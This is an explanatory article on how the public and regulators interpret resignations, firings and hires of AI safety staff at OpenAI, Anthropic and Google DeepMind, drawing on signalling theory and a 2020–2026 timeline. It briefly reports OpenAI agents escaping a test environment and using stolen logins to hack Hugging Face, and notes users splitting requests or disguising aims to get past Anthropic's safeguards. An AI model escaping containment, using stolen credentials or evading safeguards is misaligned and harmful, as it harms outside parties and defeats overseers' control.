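# How departures and hires of AI safety staff are read by regulators and the public

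## Safety staff at AI companies and why outsiders watch them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety staff, whose main job is to work out how the company's models could cause severe harm and to prevent it. These harms, usually called frontier risk, include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. When safety staff join a company, leave or lose their jobs, lawmakers, regulators, journalists and the public often take the move as evidence of how seriously the company treats frontier risk.

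Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, wrote that departures matter because they may show how careful OpenAI is and whether the profit motive is leading it to take dangerous steps. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and it has presented itself as the more safety-minded company ever since. By October 2026 such exits were so common that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called his own resignation "something of a cliché" in an essay that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quoted.

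### What safety staff do

Alignment research is the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Some of it concerns future systems. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed in May 2024, was supposed to find ways of controlling systems more capable than all humans combined. Goldman notes that some of the most effective methods for stopping current chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people who were studying how to control future systems. Alignment researchers also try to keep a model's reasoning readable, so that a monitor can catch an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) planning something it should not.

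Other staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm or do it unprompted. An evaluator might give the model a simulated computer network and see whether it can break in. At Anthropic, Logan Graham leads the effort to stress-test models for future threats to national security, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The tests carry risks too. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for the inquiry.

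Safeguards are protections for a model in use, such as filters on its answers and monitoring for misuse. The people who build them face users who adapt to these protections. In *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, Rai (2026) reports Anthropic's account that users disguised their aims, split a request across several sessions or went through third-party services to get past its safeguards.

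Governance staff write a company's safety rules and its public safety documents. The central document is the safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He also helped create the company's system cards, which give the public information about each model.

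### Who can delay a release

Most safety staff can only advise. When OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, its stated task was "making recommendations" to the company. That September, OpenAI made it a board committee with authority to delay a launch. Below it is the internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final word to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. A researcher who finds a problem therefore has to persuade someone more senior. Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were still trying to do so after OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of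 trust’* reports that they addressed an open letter to board members, the safety and security committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council.

AI companies do sometimes cancel launches over safety concerns. OpenAI did so with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. But outsiders can't tell from a cancellation alone whether safety staff, executives or directors insisted on it, so when a particular person leaves, it is hard to know how much authority they had.

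### Why outsiders look at people

Outsiders can see almost none of the evidence that would settle the matter directly. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may now see, depending on the evaluation: saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and the researchers themselves. Other outsiders ordinarily see none of this.

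Even the assessors cannot publish everything they learn. One of them, Apollo Research, announced its terms, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026, argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

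Anyone can find evidence of a staff change. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, written in May 2024, took the date of one departure from a LinkedIn profile. It also checked the credits on a five-month-old OpenAI announcement about safety research grants and found that three of the ten contributors outside administration and communications were still at the company. People who leave can also disclose facts that were not public. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, revealed in his resignation post that the team had been short of computing power. A resignation is not necessarily a good measure of safety, but it is one of the few things an outsider can observe without the company's permission.

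### The kinds of staff change and what people infer from them

Outsiders watch for changes such as departures, hires, promotions, transfers between teams, and the opening or closing of a team. They pay the most attention when an employee leaves and publicly explains why, usually with criticism or a warning. Observers tend to infer that the employee saw something troubling and could not fix it from inside. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week of February 2026, Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* asked whether commercial pressure was beginning to outweigh safety commitments at both companies.

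Observers also look at what the leaver gave up. AI companies pay partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set period. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than any before it. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

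Outsiders can learn little from a single quiet departure, so they look at many together. Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had recently left OpenAI and interpreted their departures as a hollowing out of its safety culture, although two of the eight had reportedly been fired over alleged leaks. Dismissals are harder to interpret because each side gives its own account. Balesni believes OpenAI fired him and his colleagues for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, while OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

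Outsiders usually think less of a company when it closes a safety team or merges it into another. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the change as part of a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. One executive was put in charge of both safety and research, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). A more favorable view is that safety researchers do more good when they work closely with the people who train the models, which is roughly the reason OpenAI gave for closing its Superalignment team in 2024.

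Hires lead people to the opposite conclusion, that a company recruiting a respected safety expert must intend to listen. People also draw conclusions from commercial hires. Goldman mentions OpenAI's new chief financial officer and chief product officer as part of a shift towards products, and reports in the same article that Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, had joined the board.

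Where people go next is also a clue. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and an outsider could have taken that as an endorsement of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 after turning down both Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels also said that he had enjoyed working at DeepMind, so his move may not have been a criticism of all three companies.

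### Three claims that observers merge

A resignation over safety can support at least three different claims, and coverage often runs them together. They need different evidence.

Some people who leave AI companies warn that the technology is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about this, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The warning is about AI in general, and plenty of people who stay in their jobs agree with it. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. If leavers and stayers share a belief, outsiders learn very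 little about how one company compares with another from hearing a leaver state it.

A separate claim is that a particular company is careless. Supporting that claim requires evidence of the company's conduct and a standard for what a careful company would do. Robinson made this kind of claim about OpenAI's culture. Coxon's position is less clear. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

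The third claim, that the company has broken a promise, is the narrowest and the easiest to check, because checking it requires only the text of the promise and a record of what happened. According to Transformer, OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, so Leike's complaint about shortages is directly relevant to whether OpenAI kept its promise. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Openly withdrawing a pledge weakens a company's commitments, but it is different from secretly violating a pledge that is still in force.

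Some exits fit none of the three well. Hitzig cited OpenAI's plan for advertising in ChatGPT and its possible effects on users. That is a serious complaint, but it has little to do with frontier risk.

### Who counts as safety staff

The Hindustan Times called Coxon the face of AI safety in a headline. For almost all of his three years in the industry, he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* still put him first on a list of people, most of whom had worked on safety for years. Mills's headline called him a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets and said in public what researchers already say in private.

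He is not the only such case. Shaya Zarkesh, who published a critical open letter to former Anthropic colleagues in November 2026, had worked on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and then led a research infrastructure team (Zarkesh, 2026, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*). *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) describes Vie McCoy, who left OpenAI in December, only as a researcher.

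Whether a departing employee is labelled "safety staff" matters partly because people in different roles see different things. Someone who writes safety reports knows what the company tested and what it chose to publish. A pretraining researcher knows how fast the models are improving and what colleagues say informally, which is useful evidence about a different question. The label also matters for judging what the company lost. When Benton left Anthropic, it had one fewer person working on safety, whereas a pretraining researcher's exit doesn't directly reduce that work. Finally, counting Coxon, Zarkesh and McCoy as safety departures gives a total that cannot sensibly be compared with the size of the safety teams.

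### Main episodes, 2020 to December 2026

- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, leaves after a dispute over a research paper.
- **December 2020:** OpenAI announces the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, who founds Anthropic with other former colleagues in 2021.
- **February 2021:** Google dismisses Margaret Mitchell, the Ethical AI team's other co-lead.
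- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI opens its Superalignment team.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- **February 2024:** William Saunders leaves the Superalignment team.
- **April 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, leaves OpenAI.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI, which closes the Superalignment team.
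- **August 2024:** Co-founder John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic.
- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, leaves OpenAI, which disbands the AGI Readiness team.
- **January 2025:** Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announces that he left OpenAI two months earlier.
- **9 February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, leaves Anthropic.
- **February 2026:** Zoë Hitzig announces her resignation from OpenAI.
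- **July 2026:** News outlets report that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety, is leaving OpenAI.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- **11 September 2026:** Joe Benton explains his August departure from Anthropic's safety team.
- **12 September 2026:** Josh Engels explains his August departure from Google DeepMind's safety team.
- **14 September 2026:** Bilal Chughtai announces his resignation from safety research at Google DeepMind.
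- **8 October 2026:** Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni go public about their dismissal by OpenAI the week before.
- **October 2026:** David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports, resigns from OpenAI.
- **26 November 2026:** Shaya Zarkesh publishes a letter about leaving Anthropic some three months earlier.
- **4 December 2026:** News reports carry Vie McCoy's resignation from OpenAI.

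## What a departure or a hire can reveal in theory

People who see a safety researcher join or leave a company want to learn how the company handles risk, which they can't observe directly. Economists and political scientists have studied this sort of inference for decades, mainly in job markets and diplomacy. Their central idea is that an act is good evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to do it when the claim is false.

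### Spence's signalling model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive, so the employer learns little from the claim alone. The employer can look at what Spence called indices, which are characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age. It can also look at what he called signals, which are characteristics that applicants choose to acquire, such as education. Acquiring a signal may involve expense, time or mental strain.

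His main example has two groups of applicants. Members of the first are worth 1 to an employer, and members of the second are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs the first group 1 and the second group only a half, because the first group finds it harder. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least T units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will then get either exactly T units or none, because any other amount takes more effort without raising their pay.

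- A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − T, compared with 1 for doing nothing. It isn't worth the trouble if T is more than 1.
- A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − T/2, and goes ahead if T is less than 2.

For any T between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer judges everyone correctly. If T is 1.5, for instance, the education would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive one would get 1.25.

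The sorting depends on education being harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however hard it was. Spence also described a stable outcome in which everybody gets the education because employers would think badly of anyone without it, so employers again learn nothing from a diploma.

A signal also has to be available at a suitable level. Spence showed that if applicants could get only 1 or 3 units of education, 1 unit would be too easy to get to set the more productive applicants apart, and 3 would take more effort and money than the higher wage was worth to them. Resignation has a similar problem because a person either resigns or stays. A researcher with moderate worries will usually stay, so an outsider may be unable to tell a company where many people are moderately worried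 from one where nobody is.

In Spence's model, an applicant's education is evidence about the applicant, whereas observers want to use a protest resignation as evidence about the employer. The leaver's sacrifice directly shows only how strongly they feel. Spence's employer also finds out later how productive each recruit is, and corrects its mistakes. Observers of AI companies rarely learn whether a company was neglecting a risk, so a bad rule of thumb for interpreting resignations could survive for years.

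Spence had in mind people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. In his model, the cost of a signal makes it credible instead. This describes most employees who resign in public, since they do it only once. Companies can build a reputation because they hire often and outsiders can check what happened to the last safety expert a company hired.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined what members and customers do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it from within, which he called voice. Voice takes effort and may fail, but people who stay can enjoy any improvement they win. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice time to work, and a believable threat to leave makes voice more powerful.

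Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's founders went to OpenAI's board to try to push Sam Altman out, and left after they failed. At the time, the public saw only their departure. Outsiders generally have difficulty telling from resignations how a company handles dissent. Few people will resign in protest if the company listens to complaints, but also if nobody there dares or cares to complain.

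Hirschman noticed that when an organisation's conduct affects everyone, people who leave are still affected by it. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. The official may therefore stay on as things get worse, hoping to limit the damage. Hirschman drew on an account of Lyndon Johnson's administration in which officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept their jobs and were allowed to dissent, but colleagues knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. Safety researchers who think AI could kill everyone face much the same choice, because quitting does not take them out of danger. Staying is therefore weak evidence that a researcher is satisfied.

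### The CSET paper and its consequences

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was then also a director of OpenAI. The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if they back down or break a promise. Spence's idea is broader, since his applicants pay for their education whatever they do afterwards.

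In practice the paper covers both cases, because it uses the four types of cost that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) set out for relations between states. Quek sorts costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether their final size depends on what the sender does next. The staffing examples in this table are illustrations.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example for a departing employee | Example for a company making a hire |
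|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens next | Gives up unvested shares | Pays a large signing bonus |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens next | Earns less for years at a nonprofit | Is bound to fund the expert's team for years |
| Tied hands | Later, but only on backing down | Looks foolish if they rejoin the company | Faces an outcry if it overrules an expert it promised to obey |
| Reducible | Now, but following through recovers the money | Spends savings on founding a watchdog that later pays a salary | Builds a testing laboratory that is worth the money only if the company uses it |

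Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each type. For three of the four, costs added credibility only when they were high. Reducible costs were the exception and added credibility even when low. If this carries over to AI companies, small sacrifices will persuade few people.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how Anthropic and OpenAI signalled their commitment to safety. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similar, and they treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic had shown "its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. They thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was a less successful signal because the release of ChatGPT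 four months earlier had overshadowed it. More generally, they argued that one organisation can send contradictory signals at the same time. Staffing decisions can also conflict in this way, as when a company hires a safety expert in the month it closes a safety team.

By Spence's standard, the Claude example is weaker than it looks. A delay is good evidence of caution only if a less cautious company would have given up more by waiting. A company with an unfinished product or too little computing power might also have waited, and it would have given up much less.

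Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper in an email, saying that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism, citing the New York Times. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better. The Decoder, citing a New Yorker report based on an unnamed source, says Altman met directors one at a time to get her replaced and misrepresented some of them as in favour. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and he regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate. Toner lost her board seat when Altman returned from his brief dismissal that November.

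The matter came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified about Altman misleading the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* gives the example of Altman misinforming a director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

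Toner had used what Hirschman calls voice, objecting from within rather than leaving, and she faced serious consequences even as a director. If a company makes voice risky, some of its critics will leave and others will go quiet. Outsiders notice the people who leave. How much they should conclude from an exit, or from the lack of one, is a question of probability.

### How far one exit should move a belief

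The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule says that the odds of the claim being true after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. All figures in the worked examples that follow are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company neglects safety, which is odds of 3 to 7. In a given year, the chance of a public exit (one that the employee explains publicly) is 0.6 at a neglectful company and 0.3 at a careful one. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a public exit doubles the odds to 6 to 7, a probability of 46%. The observer should be more worried, but should still think the company is slightly more likely to be careful than neglectful. The chance of a year without a public exit is 0.4 at a neglectful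 company and 0.7 at a careful one, so after such a year the probability of neglect falls to 20%.

The absence of a public exit is reassuring here only because employees were free to speak, and many people who leave are not. Under a non-disparagement agreement, a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI used such terms until 2024. If these agreements cut the chance of a public exit to 0.1 at a neglectful company and 0.05 at a careful one, a year of silence leaves the observer's belief that the company is neglectful at 29%, almost where it started.

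A public exit despite the contract would still raise the belief to 46%, because the ratio is still 2. But if only a serious problem would drive someone to break the contract, the chance of such an exit at a careful company might be as low as 0.02. The ratio would then be 5, and the observer's belief should rise to 68%.

### The size of the team

A single exit means less at a company with a large safety team, because large teams lose people every year. Suppose each safety employee has a 4% chance of a public exit in a year at a neglectful company and a 2% chance at a careful one, and that employees decide independently.

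With 20 safety staff, the chance of at least one exit is 56% at the neglectful company and 33% at the careful one. Learning that someone has left raises the observer's probability that the company is neglectful from 30% to 42%. With 300 staff, at least one exit is nearly certain at either company, so a newspaper report that someone has resigned raises that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

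The number of exits is still very informative. At these rates, an observer would expect about 12 exits a year from a neglectful company with 300 safety staff and about 6 from a careful company of the same size. A belief that starts at 30% should change as follows.

| Public exits in a year, from 300 safety staff | Belief that the company is neglectful |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6% |
| 9 | 35% |
| 12 | 82% |

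Real observers can't be nearly this precise. They would need to know how many safety staff the company has and what rate of departures is normal for a careful company.

The rate can also mislead when companies employ different kinds of people. A company with no safety staff will have no safety resignations, while one that recruits the most worried people in the field and encourages them to argue may have many. In that case the likelihood ratio could fall below 1, and a resignation would be mild evidence in the company's favour.

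### What a public exit costs the person who leaves

Unvested shares, like those Coxon gave up at Anthropic, are the easiest cost to measure. But Spence's model requires the sacrifice to be harder for a pretender than for a sincere critic, as well as large. It probably is harder, since people who believe that their employer is endangering the world may not want to profit from it. But an employee who doubts only the business, and expects the share price to fall, will also find the shares easy to give up.

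Mills notes that other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked for years and had presumably received their stock, so they gave up less by leaving. But they may have risked more by speaking, because public criticism could lower the value of shares they still owned, while Coxon had no Anthropic shares left to lose when he spoke. An observer should therefore consider what someone gave up by leaving separately from what they risked by criticising.

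People who leave also lose access to unreleased models, computing power and the colleagues who make decisions. A safety researcher who cares about the outcome values this access more than one who is there for the salary, so sincere researchers lose the most by leaving, which is the reverse of what Spence's model requires. Many sincere critics will stay as long as they think they have some influence. When one does leave, a plausible reading is that they had concluded they had almost no influence, which is a more specific message than general alarm about AI.

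Leaving is less of a sacrifice for someone who has a job at a rival. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike criticised OpenAI as he left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of the month. Joining a competitor gives a leaver a reason to make the old employer look bad. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so a sincere critic who wants to go on studying them has hardly anywhere else to work. Sincere and self-interested leavers would both take such a job, so taking it reveals little about their motives. Leaving with no job in prospect is stronger evidence of sincerity, unless the person is already rich.

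### Sincere critics can be wrong

When an employee gives up money to leave, that is evidence that they believe what they say, but the amount they give up can't show whether they are right.

Suppose that half the safety staff at a neglectful company believe it is neglectful, and that a quarter of the staff at a careful company believe the same of theirs, because they see only part of its work or hold it to a very high standard. At both companies, another 10% would make the accusation insincerely, out of a grudge or a wish for attention. A randomly chosen employee will then make the accusation with probability 0.6 at the neglectful company and 0.35 at the careful one. An observer who initially sees a 30% chance that the company is neglectful will raise it to 42% on hearing the accusation. If the employee gives up a fortune to make it, and the observer therefore rules out insincerity, the probabilities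 of an accusation fall to 0.5 and 0.25, and the observer's estimate rises to 46%. A larger sacrifice could not raise it further, because the only remaining doubt is about the employee's judgement.

Evidence about how a departing employee came to their belief would help outsiders judge it. The employee's role matters, as do their past predictions and whether colleagues reached the same view independently. If the employee can prove that the company broke a promise, their motives and what they gave up by leaving hardly matter.

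### Other reasons for leaving

Most people who leave jobs do so for ordinary reasons. Safety work at an AI company can be exhausting, and rival employers pay well for the same skills. A departure without an explanation is therefore weak evidence about the company. Suppose that in a typical year 12% of safety staff leave a careful company for any reason, and 14% leave a neglectful one. An observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is neglectful should raise that estimate to only 33% after hearing that a particular employee has left.

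These causes are also hard to separate from neglect. Some people burn out from working too hard on something they enjoyed, and others from spending a year losing arguments. A better offer may be the whole reason for a move, or it may have let an unhappy employee finally afford to leave. Even an honest leaver may not know which reason applied. Public explanations reduce the ambiguity, but leavers have some incentive to describe a mixed decision as a principled one.

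Exits also come in clusters, as when colleagues leave to start a company together, follow a manager they like, or react to the same reorganisation. The 12 exits in the table above would raise the belief to 82% if 12 people had decided separately. If the 300 staff were 100 groups of three friends, and each group stayed or left together, the same 12 exits would reflect four decisions, and the belief should rise only to 49%. Observers who count resignations therefore need to find out how many leavers decided independently. A cluster may still be important news, because the event that set it off may be serious, but then the event is most of the evidence.

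### The effect on those who stay

An exit can change the company as well as reveal something about it. Hirschman began his book with the Nigerian railways, which went on giving poor service even though competition from trucks should have forced them to improve. The customers who minded bad service most switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest.

Safety teams could deteriorate in the same way. The first to leave may well be the people who object most and have the best offers elsewhere. The remaining staff would be fewer and, on average, less inclined to object, so the company's next risky decision would meet less resistance. Fortune reported that OpenAI disbanded Leike's team after its key members had left, and described the result as a concentration of control in Altman and his allies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper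 on weaknesses in AI governance, cites the same departures and argues that nothing outside the company compensates for the loss of such people. Companies write their own safety commitments, judge whether they have met them, and can revise them alone.

This also affects how outsiders should interpret a later year without resignations. A team of 20 might lose its four determined critics in one year and have no resignations the next. An observer who applied the first Bayesian example mechanically would then lower the estimate of neglect, even though the company had lost its internal opposition. The fall in resignations would only show that the people likely to resign had already done so.

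Departures can weaken the staff who remain, but they can also strengthen them. Threats to leave become more believable once somebody has carried one out, and managers who want to avoid a second resignation may start to listen. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard the remaining staff are to replace. A company that can easily fill vacancies has little to fear from further threats, although if the new hires are just as critical, the internal opposition will continue.

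### What a hire reveals

Spence's model applies more directly to a hire than to a departure, because the company itself sends the signal. A hire reveals little if a careless company could have made the same appointment at a similar cost, and often it could. Hiring a well-known safety researcher costs little compared with training a model, and it brings good publicity whether or not anyone takes the researcher's advice. A hire that improves a company's image without changing its decisions is a symbolic appointment.

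Suppose 80% of careful companies and 70% of neglectful ones would hire a prominent head of safety in a given year. News of such a hire should lower the observer's estimate of the chance that the company is neglectful only from 30% to 27%. If every company had a head of safety because the lack of one would look bad, the hire would reveal nothing, like the diploma that everyone gets in Spence's second outcome, though the lack of one would still be a bad sign.

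A company can make the appointment more informative by attaching powers to it that a careless company would not want to grant. Authority to stop a launch is the clearest case. A careful company loses little by granting it, since it would have postponed a dangerous launch anyway, while a careless company would lose launches it wanted. The careless company therefore gives up more by making the same commitment, which is the condition Spence identified. If 40% of careful companies and only 5% of careless ones would grant such authority, an appointment that includes it should lower an observer's estimate that the company is careless from 30% to 5%. A guaranteed budget, a right to publish, or protection against dismissal could work in a similar way.

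These powers have to last. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* says that, without evidence, outsiders may be right to doubt that claims about the safe use of AI are true or will stay true. An appointment is evidence mainly about the day the company makes it. A signing bonus is gone once the company has paid it, but outsiders can check later whether a yearly budget or a veto is still in place.

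The expert's decision to accept is a second piece of evidence. Respected researchers risk their reputations when they join a company, and some will have asked hard questions first. But they also gain a salary and a chance to work on the best models, so accepting is not much of a sacrifice. They also know less than the people who leave, because they have only seen what the company showed them in interviews, while someone who resigns after two years has watched it make decisions. If a sincere recruit and a sincere leaver disagree about the same company, the leaver usually has the better evidence, provided the leaver worked close to the decisions in question.

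## What departing staff said and how their claims held up

For sixteen well-known departures between 2020 and December 2026, we can compare what departing staff said with what came out later. Some of their statements are factual allegations, which documents or witnesses could settle. Others are judgements of a company's culture, on which honest colleagues can differ, or forecasts, which can only be checked later.

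### Anthropic's founders

When Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, neither side mentioned a quarrel. OpenAI said it supported the move and that he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic.

Before OpenAI accepted a large investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to a New Yorker investigation published years later and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. At the top was a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent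 of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

The contract could show what the provision said, but the account of the confrontation comes largely from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's closest rival. He also co-led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, so he was one of the company's main model builders as well as a critic of its safety decisions.

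### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The dispute at Google that same month was about the harms of existing language models rather than frontier risk. Timnit Gebru had written a paper with Margaret Mitchell and others, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the energy large models use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Gebru said Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, then fired her after she set conditions for staying. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper overlooked relevant work and that the company had accepted her resignation.

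Later events mostly supported Gebru on the paper. It passed peer review and appeared at an academic conference in March 2021, and internal messages showed that Google had asked other researchers not to portray its technology negatively. Google's chief executive apologised to staff for the effect of her departure, but the company never agreed that it had fired her.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for examples of how Google had treated Gebru, and she presented her punishment as a result of speaking up. Both accounts could be true, because a company can punish a critic for breaking a rule that it lets others break.

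### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024 with a warm farewell, saying he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Yet the previous autumn he had sent secret memos to three other directors, discussed with them whether Altman was fit to run the company, and voted to dismiss him. His farewell gave no sign of how serious his doubts had been.

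Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, was much more open. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point, according to OODA Loop. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). But he ended by telling colleagues that he believed they could change the culture and that he was counting on them (Goldman, 2024). Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

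Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That is a judgement, but he also made an allegation that was easy to check. He said OpenAI had asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing his vested shares, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. He refused to sign. Exit documents that journalists obtained in May contained the threat. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

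Kokotajlo also told the New York Times in June that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February, said he did not want to work for the Titanic of AI. He told a US Senate hearing in September that there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in 2023, but apparently not into the systems where it builds its models. The break-in shows that OpenAI's security had weaknesses, but it doesn't confirm the one Saunders described.

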